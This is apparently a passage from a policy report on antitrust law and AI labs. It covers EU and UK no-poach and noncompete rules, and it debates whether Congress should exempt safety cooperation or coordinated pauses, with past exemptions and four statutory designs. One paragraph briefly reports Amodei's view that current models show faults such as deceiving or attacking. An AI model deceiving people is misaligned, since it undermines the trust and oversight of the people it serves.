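In the Commission's 2024 policy brief, Aresu and colleagues conclude that no-poach agreements generally restrict competition by object. They count promises not to cold-call employees and promises that bind only one side as no-poach agreements. They argue that employers who want to protect trade secrets have less restrictive options, such as confidentiality agreements and paid leave before a departing employee joins a competitor.

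They also list noncompetes among the milder means. Article 101 generally does not apply to a noncompete, because an employee is not a company, and employees can see the clause and ask for compensation. Some national laws require compensation. A German employer, for example, must pay at least half of the person's former pay while the restriction lasts. California voids nearly all employee noncompetes, so a lab with offices in both Germany and California can't use the same contract for all its employees.

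The brief is also stricter than American courts about ancillary restraints. In the earlier example, two labs test each other's models for four months and promise not to solicit the 20 people each has assigned. In California, the Ninth Circuit's *Aya* decision supports that promise if it is reasonably necessary. In the EU, the labs would have to show that the project would be "impossible to carry out" without it, not just harder or less profitable. The promise might meet that test because it is short and covers few people, but the labs would need evidence that confidentiality agreements and notice periods would not be enough.

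The Commission imposed its first fine for a no-poach agreement in June 2025. Delivery Hero, a German food delivery company, had bought a minority stake in its Spanish competitor Glovo in 2018 and took control in 2022. In between, the two agreed not to poach each other's employees, exchanged sensitive information and divided up national markets, according to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Fines Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 Million*. The fine covered all three practices, so it is a poor guide to the likely fine for a no-poach agreement alone.

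The Commission found that the minority stake had made the collusion easier. The same risk could arise in AI, where Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic while building their own models. Enforcers have also looked at an industry close to the labs. Morgan Lewis' *Fair Wages, Fair Play* (2024) reports surprise inspections of companies that build data centers, over suspected no-poach agreements.

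The Court of Justice gave its first ruling on a standalone no-poach agreement on April 30, 2026. In April 2020, after COVID-19 interrupted the season, clubs in Portugal's top two football divisions announced that none of them would hire a player who had ended his contract because of the pandemic. Portugal's competition authority fined 31 clubs a total of €11.3 million, according to Simmons & Simmons' *European Commission imposes €329m fines on food delivery companies*. The clubs appealed, and a Portuguese court asked the Court of Justice how to apply Article 101.

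The judges compared the pact to companies dividing up their suppliers and said that it restricts competition by object unless a specific examination shows otherwise. But they accepted that the clubs might have aimed to promote competition. If rich clubs had signed their rivals' players halfway through the season, the championship would no longer have been a fair contest. The judges left the final decision to the Portuguese court.

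Derecho Mercantil España, a Spanish commercial law blog, complained in *Tondela Ruling* (2026) that cartels are now prohibited "except if they are benign cartels." The labs should not count on that reading, because the judgment separates aims that favor competition from aims that are legitimate but neutral for competition, and keeping a safety team together looks like the second kind. Labs also differ from football clubs, which need one another to produce a championship, because a lab can build a model without its competitors.

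### Britain's rules for employers and workers

Since leaving the EU, Britain has applied only its own Competition Act 1998, which forbids much the same agreements as Article 101 and excuses them on similar conditions. Unlike under EU law, individuals in Britain can go to prison for up to five years for some cartels, including agreements to limit production or supply. The offense does not apply if the companies publish the details in official gazettes before they start, so executives who agreed to pause AI development and published the agreement this way might avoid prosecution, though their companies could still face fines.

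The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a guide for employers, *Competing for talent*, in September 2025. Ashurst notes that under this guide a no-poach agreement can be unlawful even if only one side makes the promise. A no-solicitation clause in a wider commercial contract can be lawful if the contract needs it and its length, subject and area are no broader than reasonably required, according to Mondaq's *Non-competes or anti-competitive*. The guide also covers exchanges of pay data. Earlier in 2025, the CMA had imposed fines of more than £4 million in a case about five sports broadcasters that shared what they paid freelancers, as Mondaq's *When hiring becomes collusion* reports.

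British courts apply a similar test of reasonableness to noncompetes. The employer must have a legitimate interest to protect, such as trade secrets, and the clause must be no wider than that interest requires. If a clause goes too far, a judge can sometimes delete part of it and enforce the rest. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), a recruitment firm had barred a senior employee for six months from being "engaged or concerned or interested" in a competitor. The UK Supreme Court struck out the word "interested", which would have stopped her from owning even a few shares, and enforced the remaining restriction.

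London-based Google DeepMind reportedly makes heavy use of this freedom. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some of its staff in Britain had six-month noncompetes, that some senior researchers had year-long ones, and that some people were paid while they waited. Google said it used noncompetes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week asking how to escape their noncompetes. A judge might find a year too long for someone whose knowledge would be out of date in six months, but few researchers would want to test that in court.

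In 2023 Britain's Conservative government said it would limit noncompetes to three months, but it left office without passing the law. In November 2025 the Labour government asked for views on options including a cap on length, a complete ban and a ban only for people paid below a certain amount. The last option would not help most AI researchers, who earn far more than any likely threshold. A three-month cap would matter more, because the longest reported noncompetes at DeepMind last a year.

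## Whether Congress should exempt safety cooperation

Only Congress can protect AI labs from federal, state and private antitrust suits in the United States all at once. It has given such protection to hospitals, universities and defense suppliers. The argument for giving it to AI labs has four premises:

1. Cooperation between labs on safety is valuable.
2. Fear of antitrust law deters it.
3. Guidance from the federal agencies cannot remove that fear, because states and private plaintiffs can still sue.
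4. Congress can write a statute that protects safety cooperation without also protecting cartels.

The case for an exemption depends on the kind of cooperation. Labs that exchange reports of attacks face little antitrust risk, so they have little need of an exemption. The risk is serious for labs that agree to pause AI development, but people disagree about whether a pause would help and whether the labs should be the ones to arrange it.

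### Whether the cooperation is worth protecting

Few people object to labs warning one another of dangers or testing one another's models. Felstead argues that joint testing finds problems that one lab's testers would miss, and that labs that disclose near misses save others from repeating them. Even the law professor Zephyr Teachout, who opposes an exemption, doesn't object to companies sharing safety information. She writes in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that they don't need to collude to do it.

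The value of slowing down is more contested. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time had little ability to deceive or attack. Studying them for such faults would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show these faults, so researchers can now study them. He believes that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if labs spent that time making models behave as intended.

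Nobody can test that estimate in advance, and it depends on enough labs joining. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refused to support the push for a slower pace. *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) doubts that the labs could form a cartel like OPEC, partly because of Zuckerberg and partly because technology executives are so competitive. An exemption would let willing labs agree, but it would not bring in Meta. The other labs would then have to either let Meta catch up or abandon the pause.

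### Whether antitrust law really deters the labs

Felstead concedes that most safety cooperation would probably survive a lawsuit. But he argues that labs may avoid cooperating anyway, because they are under commercial pressure and a lawsuit would be expensive even if they won. Abbott adds that companies give up projects too easily when the public would get most of the benefit.

Suppose a joint testing program is worth $10 million to a lab and $500 million to everyone else. The lab's lawyers estimate a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost it $1 billion, so the expected cost is $20 million. The lab declines to join, although the program's total value far exceeds that cost. Even a small legal risk could therefore deter a lab, but there is little evidence on whether it does.

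The best evidence for an exemption is the testimony to Congress by Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, about the labs' caution over distillation. His testimony is specific, but he speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption. Anthropic has said for years that clearer rules would help, but it has not named a project it dropped because the rules were unclear.

Zuckerberg's refusal may not be better evidence. Constantin reports that Zuckerberg cited "liability & competition," but he seems to have meant that these already make labs careful, since Constantin says the subscribers suing the other labs make the same argument.

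Some evidence also suggests that antitrust law does not deter labs from cooperating. Labs have shared information, tested each other's released models and held private talks, and none is publicly known to have asked for a business review letter first.

The evidence is unclear on what companies do when an antitrust exemption begins or ends. Accounts conflict about what happened when the 2015 cybersecurity exemption lapsed in 2025. A group of universities disbanded within weeks of losing its exemption in 2022, but students were already suing its members, which may also explain the decision. Teaching hospitals ran a joint hiring system without an exemption for half a century before Congress granted one.

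Antitrust law has probably made the labs more cautious about acting together against distillers, but there is little sign that it has stopped joint testing. Congress could learn more by asking the labs, in confidence if necessary, for legal advice that led them to drop a particular project. A lab that could not produce any would have a weak case for a new statute.

A joint pause is different because antitrust law is meant to deter it. Lawyers' fear of liability is also well founded, as *Buist v. Anthropic* shows. More evidence of that fear would add little, because Congress has to decide whether it wants labs to make such agreements at all.

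### Whether guidance would be enough

The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants the agencies to create a safe harbor and does not ask for a statute. It argues that the government will have less need for heavy-handed regulation if companies can work together against risks. The institute quotes Ella Duus, now a fellow at the research organization RAND, who calls a safe harbor "cost-effective for both industry and the government." The agencies could write a safe harbor without waiting for Congress and revise it as the technology changes.

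In 2023, Anthropic told a federal agency that regulators should explain what safety coordination the law already permits. By September 2026, Amodei wanted a waiver, and the subject had shifted from common tests to restrictions on output. Agencies can reassure labs that want to write a common test by issuing guidance, but they cannot make it lawful for competitors to restrict output.

Guidance also cannot stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, as Felstead acknowledges. State officials are unlikely to be passive. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to pass safety and transparency laws without shielding the leading companies from competition. For joint research, though, the 1984 research statute already gives the labs some protection by limiting what states and private plaintiffs can recover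 from a venture that has notified the agencies. Guidance is therefore insufficient mainly for pauses, and partly for sharing information.

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. It offered two positions, that existing law is enough or that labs need an exemption or guidance. The experts most often favored guidance without an exemption. One saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions," but admitted that the lack of an exemption might discourage some useful cooperation. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. A third thought it would be best to regulate AI developers directly. Only one seemed open to an exemption, and that person would also have accepted guidance.

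The survey is weak evidence of what antitrust experts in general think, because the Chamber chose the panel, quoted its members anonymously and did not say how many answered. The experts' reasons are more useful. One objected that existing law could permit a slowdown only if agencies and courts weighed safety against lost competition, which the Supreme Court's decision about the engineers arguably forbids. This objection is right, but it also counts against the majority's answer. The Chamber asked about slowing the release of AI, and if labs agreed to do that, no guidance would protect them from a class action.

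### The case against an exemption

Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the first public sign of how the Trump administration saw the request. He said he was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that when companies ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off." He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors.

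Granting both the antitrust exemption and the new regulations is worse than granting either alone. Suppose four labs agree to slow down and stop improving their products. Normally a fifth company could win their customers by releasing something better. But if the regulations require every developer to spend $200 million on compliance, the fifth company may never start, and the four can go on selling old models at the old price. The exemption would allow the labs to make their agreement, and the regulations could keep a new competitor from undermining it.

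Other officials and commentators have made the same accusation more bluntly. According to the headline of a Law360 report, the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging." Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture." The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes a demand that the labs stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel." In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's lead gives it an obvious interest in slowing the race.

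A reply on Anthropic's behalf, archived by The Code, says that the company tries to design proposals that slow the leading labs and help smaller ones. California's 2025 AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic would prefer to pace frontier development by limiting only the very best models, leaving everyone else free to catch up.

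This is a fairly good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to keep out start-ups, because a company that wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose standing still while others narrowed the gap. But an exemption would not require labs to follow Anthropic's preferred design, and four labs could use the same statute to agree on terms that suited them better. The answer also doesn't address the harm to customers, who would wait longer for better models whichever lab led.

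Teachout objects to exempting AI companies from any ordinary law. She argues that the threat of lawsuits makes companies careful, that investors avoid products that carry heavy liability, and that enforcement should be spread among many enforcers so that nobody can capture all of it. She thinks labs that could collude would escape the usual pressure of liability.

An antitrust exemption alone would not stop an injured person from suing a lab for negligence, but it could make the lawsuit harder to win, because a company can defend itself by showing that it followed industry practice. If all the labs had agreed on a weak test, each could say that it had met the industry standard. A court might still find the whole industry careless, but the injured person could not point to a more careful competitor. The threat of a lawsuit is weakest, though, for the disasters that worry Amodei most, because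 a lab that caused a pandemic could not pay for the damage.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and instead propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has better leadership. Labs could start such talks now, with the same precautions that joint testing needs, though they could not agree to a pause.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has proposed a system of private governance in which the government would license private bodies to write safety standards and check that developers meet them. Developers that chose to join one would get some protection from lawsuits over harm. Each lab would answer to its chosen body without having to promise its competitors anything. But if every lab chose the same body and it told them all to hold back their models, customers might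 still allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Ball's plan would therefore need its own antitrust clause if Congress wanted these bodies to control the pace of development.

### How earlier exemptions turned out

American teaching hospitals have filled most of their training posts through a central matching system since 1952. New doctors and hospitals rank each other, and doctors agree in advance to accept the one hospital an algorithm assigns them. In 2002 several doctors sued, claiming that the match kept them from negotiating with more than one hospital and that hospitals held down pay by sharing salary data.

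In February 2004 a federal judge allowed the main claims to go ahead. Two months later Congress passed a pension funding law that also declared the match lawful and barred courts from admitting participation in it as evidence of an antitrust violation. The law covered pending cases, and the judge dismissed the suit that August. The law did not protect hospitals that agreed on what to pay, but it assigned no agency to check for such agreements, and excluding participation in the match as evidence made them harder to prove.

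Economists still disagree about whether the match lowers pay. Niederle and Roth (2003) found no difference in salaries between medical specialties that used a match for advanced training and those that did not. Bulow and Levin (2006) used a mathematical model to show that a match can lower salaries, because a hospital sets one salary for a post and cannot raise it for a particular doctor. In May 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on whether to keep the exemption, which had lasted for two decades without any requirement that Congress review it.

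The college financial aid exemption had an expiry date and stricter conditions. Ivy League universities and MIT used to meet each year to agree on how much aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. The Justice Department sued them in 1991. Congress then allowed some cooperation, most importantly in section 568 of a 1994 education law. Universities could agree to give aid only to students who needed it and to use a common method to measure need, but not on how much to offer a particular student. To qualify, a university had to admit all its students without considering whether they could pay.

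No agency checked whether the universities admitted students without considering their ability to pay. In 2006 Congress's audit office found that the exemption had not significantly affected what students paid, which suggests that it had done little harm or good by then. In January 2022 students sued a group of leading universities, alleging that some had favored the children of wealthy donors. If so, those universities had considered ability to pay, and the exemption did not apply. The judge let the case continue. Congress allowed the exemption to expire that September, and by 2025 twelve of the seventeen universities in the case had settled for a total of about $320 million.

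In that case, the universities had relied on a statute for decades, and the lawsuit depended on whether they had met one of its conditions. Plaintiffs could similarly argue that AI labs had not met the Banks–Schiff bill's "exclusive purpose" condition. A lab could cooperate for five years believing it was exempt, and then a jury could find that it had never qualified.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, works differently because the government takes part from the start. If the president finds that conditions may directly threaten national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure, officials may bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials run the meetings and keep a transcript,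 and both antitrust agencies monitor what the companies do. An agreement lasts at most five years unless the government renews it.

Companies that prove they followed an approved agreement have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones. They lose the defense if they acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

The Maritime Administration has long used section 708 to plan with shipping companies how they would carry military cargo in an emergency. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies during the pandemic. The final text came about three months after the first public meeting, which is slow for an emergency, even if fast for a government. The agreement's effect on supplies is hard to determine because high prices and government orders were also pushing companies to produce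 more.

Both agreements were meant to increase supply, whereas a joint pause in AI development would reduce it, at least for a while. The government could argue that a pause protected critical infrastructure from cyberattacks by AI, but a court might doubt that Congress meant section 708 to cover such an agreement. Section 708 is therefore more useful as a model for a new statute than as authority for a pause today.

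### Four ways to write the law

If several labs agreed to delay their next models for three months because of a danger they had all found, and the delay cost their subscribers $60 million, ordinary antitrust law could make the labs pay three times that amount, or $180 million. Congress could change that in four ways.

| Design | Who decides whether the delay is justified | What subscribers could recover |
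|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The labs | Nothing |
| Rule of reason with single damages | A court, afterward | Up to $60 million, plus interest and legal fees |
| Government-supervised agreement | Officials, beforehand | Nothing if the labs followed the approved plan, otherwise up to $180 million |
| Legal duty to delay | Congress or a regulator | Nothing, because each lab only obeyed the law |

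Full immunity gives labs the most certainty but leaves everyone else with the least protection. Immunity makes more sense for exchanges of information, which rarely hurt anyone. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a short bill, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which Felstead reproduces in part. It would let companies exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a risk from a frontier model. The institute would also let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption covered, though customers would get no compensation.

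The research statute applies the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs to single damages. Felstead would amend it to also cover pauses, if labs could show a link to reducing risk and used a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The advantage is that a court could still condemn a bad agreement.

But the amendment might help the labs less than it seems to. Under the research statute, courts must consider the factors "affecting competition," and the Supreme Court has held that danger to the public is not such a factor. A lab could therefore win the right to a full hearing under the rule of reason and then be unable to use its best argument. For the amendment to work, Congress would have to let courts count a lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit. Judges would then have to decide how many months of delay a given reduction in risk was worth, which they are poorly equipped to do.

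Government supervision gives that decision to officials who can hire technical experts. It also partly answers Ferguson, because labs could not write their own terms in private. Its success would depend heavily on the officials, who might approve whatever the largest labs wanted or refuse out of hostility to one company. Requiring them to publish their reasons for each approval would help, and so would a short expiry date. The Banks–Schiff bill would require much less, since labs would have to notify the Justice Department of a joint delay but would not need its approval.

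The president cannot suspend antitrust law by signing an informal accord with AI companies. In September 2026 Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies backed a White House accord on AI, which Amodei says contained recommendations similar to his plan for outside evaluators. Each company may follow the accord independently, but companies that agree among themselves how fast to develop their models would need protection under section 708 or a new statute.

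A legal duty avoids the antitrust problem, because labs that obey a law have not conspired with one another. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development at the frontier. A duty would also bind Meta and any other lab that refused to join a private agreement. The labs would not need to inspect or penalize one another, since the government would do it.

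Congress would have to write the duty precisely. If the law told the labs to "develop AI at a responsible pace" and left them to settle the details together, their discussions would raise the same antitrust problem as before. It would be safer for a regulator to set the waiting period, or the test a model must pass. A duty can also entrench large companies if small ones can't afford to comply, so the objection about moats still applies. And Congress may take years to act, whereas labs could sign a private agreement in a week.

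For pauses, a legal duty seems the best of the four options, though supervised agreements could serve temporarily if a danger appears before Congress acts. Withholding a technology from the public is a political decision, and competitors who profit from the result should not make it alone. For exchanges of information, a narrow immunity is reasonable, but Congress should first ask for better evidence that the labs need it.

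### What a narrow exemption would leave out

Abbott's proposal for agency safe harbors excludes naked agreements on price, output, wages or customers. Abbott strongly supports cooperation, but because the list includes output, the proposal would not protect a naked agreement to pause. Congress could use most of the same exclusions in a statute.

Suppose three labs meet because one of them has found that its new model can help people make a dangerous virus. That lab describes the test that revealed this and offers to run it on the others' models. A good information-sharing exemption would cover both steps. If someone then asks when the other labs plan to release their next models, the exemption should not cover the answer, because the labs don't need release dates to run the test. If the labs want to agree to delay their releases, they should have to go through a supervised process, and the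 agreement should last until the models pass the test rather than until a date chosen for commercial reasons.

During the delay, one executive suggests that nobody cut subscription prices, and another suggests that nobody hire the researchers who are now waiting for work. Neither suggestion has anything to do with the virus. The statute should expressly exclude agreements on prices, customers, pay or hiring from its protection, whatever reason the companies give.

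None of the proposals discussed here expressly covers hiring. Abbott excludes agreements on wages, and Felstead's list of useful cooperation does not mention recruitment. But a statute that doesn't mention hiring could still be read to exempt no-poach agreements. The Law Reform Institute's draft protects "assistance" in reducing a risk, and a lab might argue that it assists a competitor by not recruiting from its safety team. The Banks–Schiff bill would let labs agree to limit AI development, and two labs that stopped hiring each other's researchers might claim to be doing that. These arguments would probably fail, since a no-poach agreement mostly saves the labs money. Still, a sentence in the statute excluding such agreements would spare researchers from litigating the question.

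Congress should also say whether the exemption overrides state law. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that states may allow antitrust remedies that federal law denies, so a statute that mentioned only the federal acts could leave labs exposed under California's Cartwright Act. Section 708 expressly covers state claims. An expiry date would make Congress review the evidence again, as it eventually did for the universities' exemption. Congress was never required to review the hospitals' exemption.

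### Prospects in the new Congress

As of early December 2026, neither chamber appears to have voted on the Banks–Schiff bill. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes its exemption as a narrow one for sharing threat information, but the bill would also let labs agree to delay their models. That provision will probably attract the most opposition. Both senators won six-year terms in 2024, so they can reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the current Congress ends. The Law Reform Institute's draft and Felstead's amendment to the research statute remain proposals.

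Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Their win improves the chances of a legal duty more than those of an exemption. The administration has so far preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president repeated that preference in September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

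A broad exemption for coordinated slowdowns has opponents in both parties. Ferguson, Sacks and Teachout, who once ran for governor of New York as a Democrat, all distrust it because they think it would benefit large companies. The attorneys general who warned against shielding the leading labs also came from both parties. An exemption limited to cooperation against attacks, model theft and distillation by foreign states has a better chance of passing, because its supporters can present it as a national security measure.

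An exemption for safety cooperation may not pass as a separate bill. Congress put the hospitals' exemption in a pension law, the universities' in an education law, and the 2015 cybersecurity exemption in a spending law. A clause on AI could pass the same way, with little debate about whether it covers hiring or release dates.
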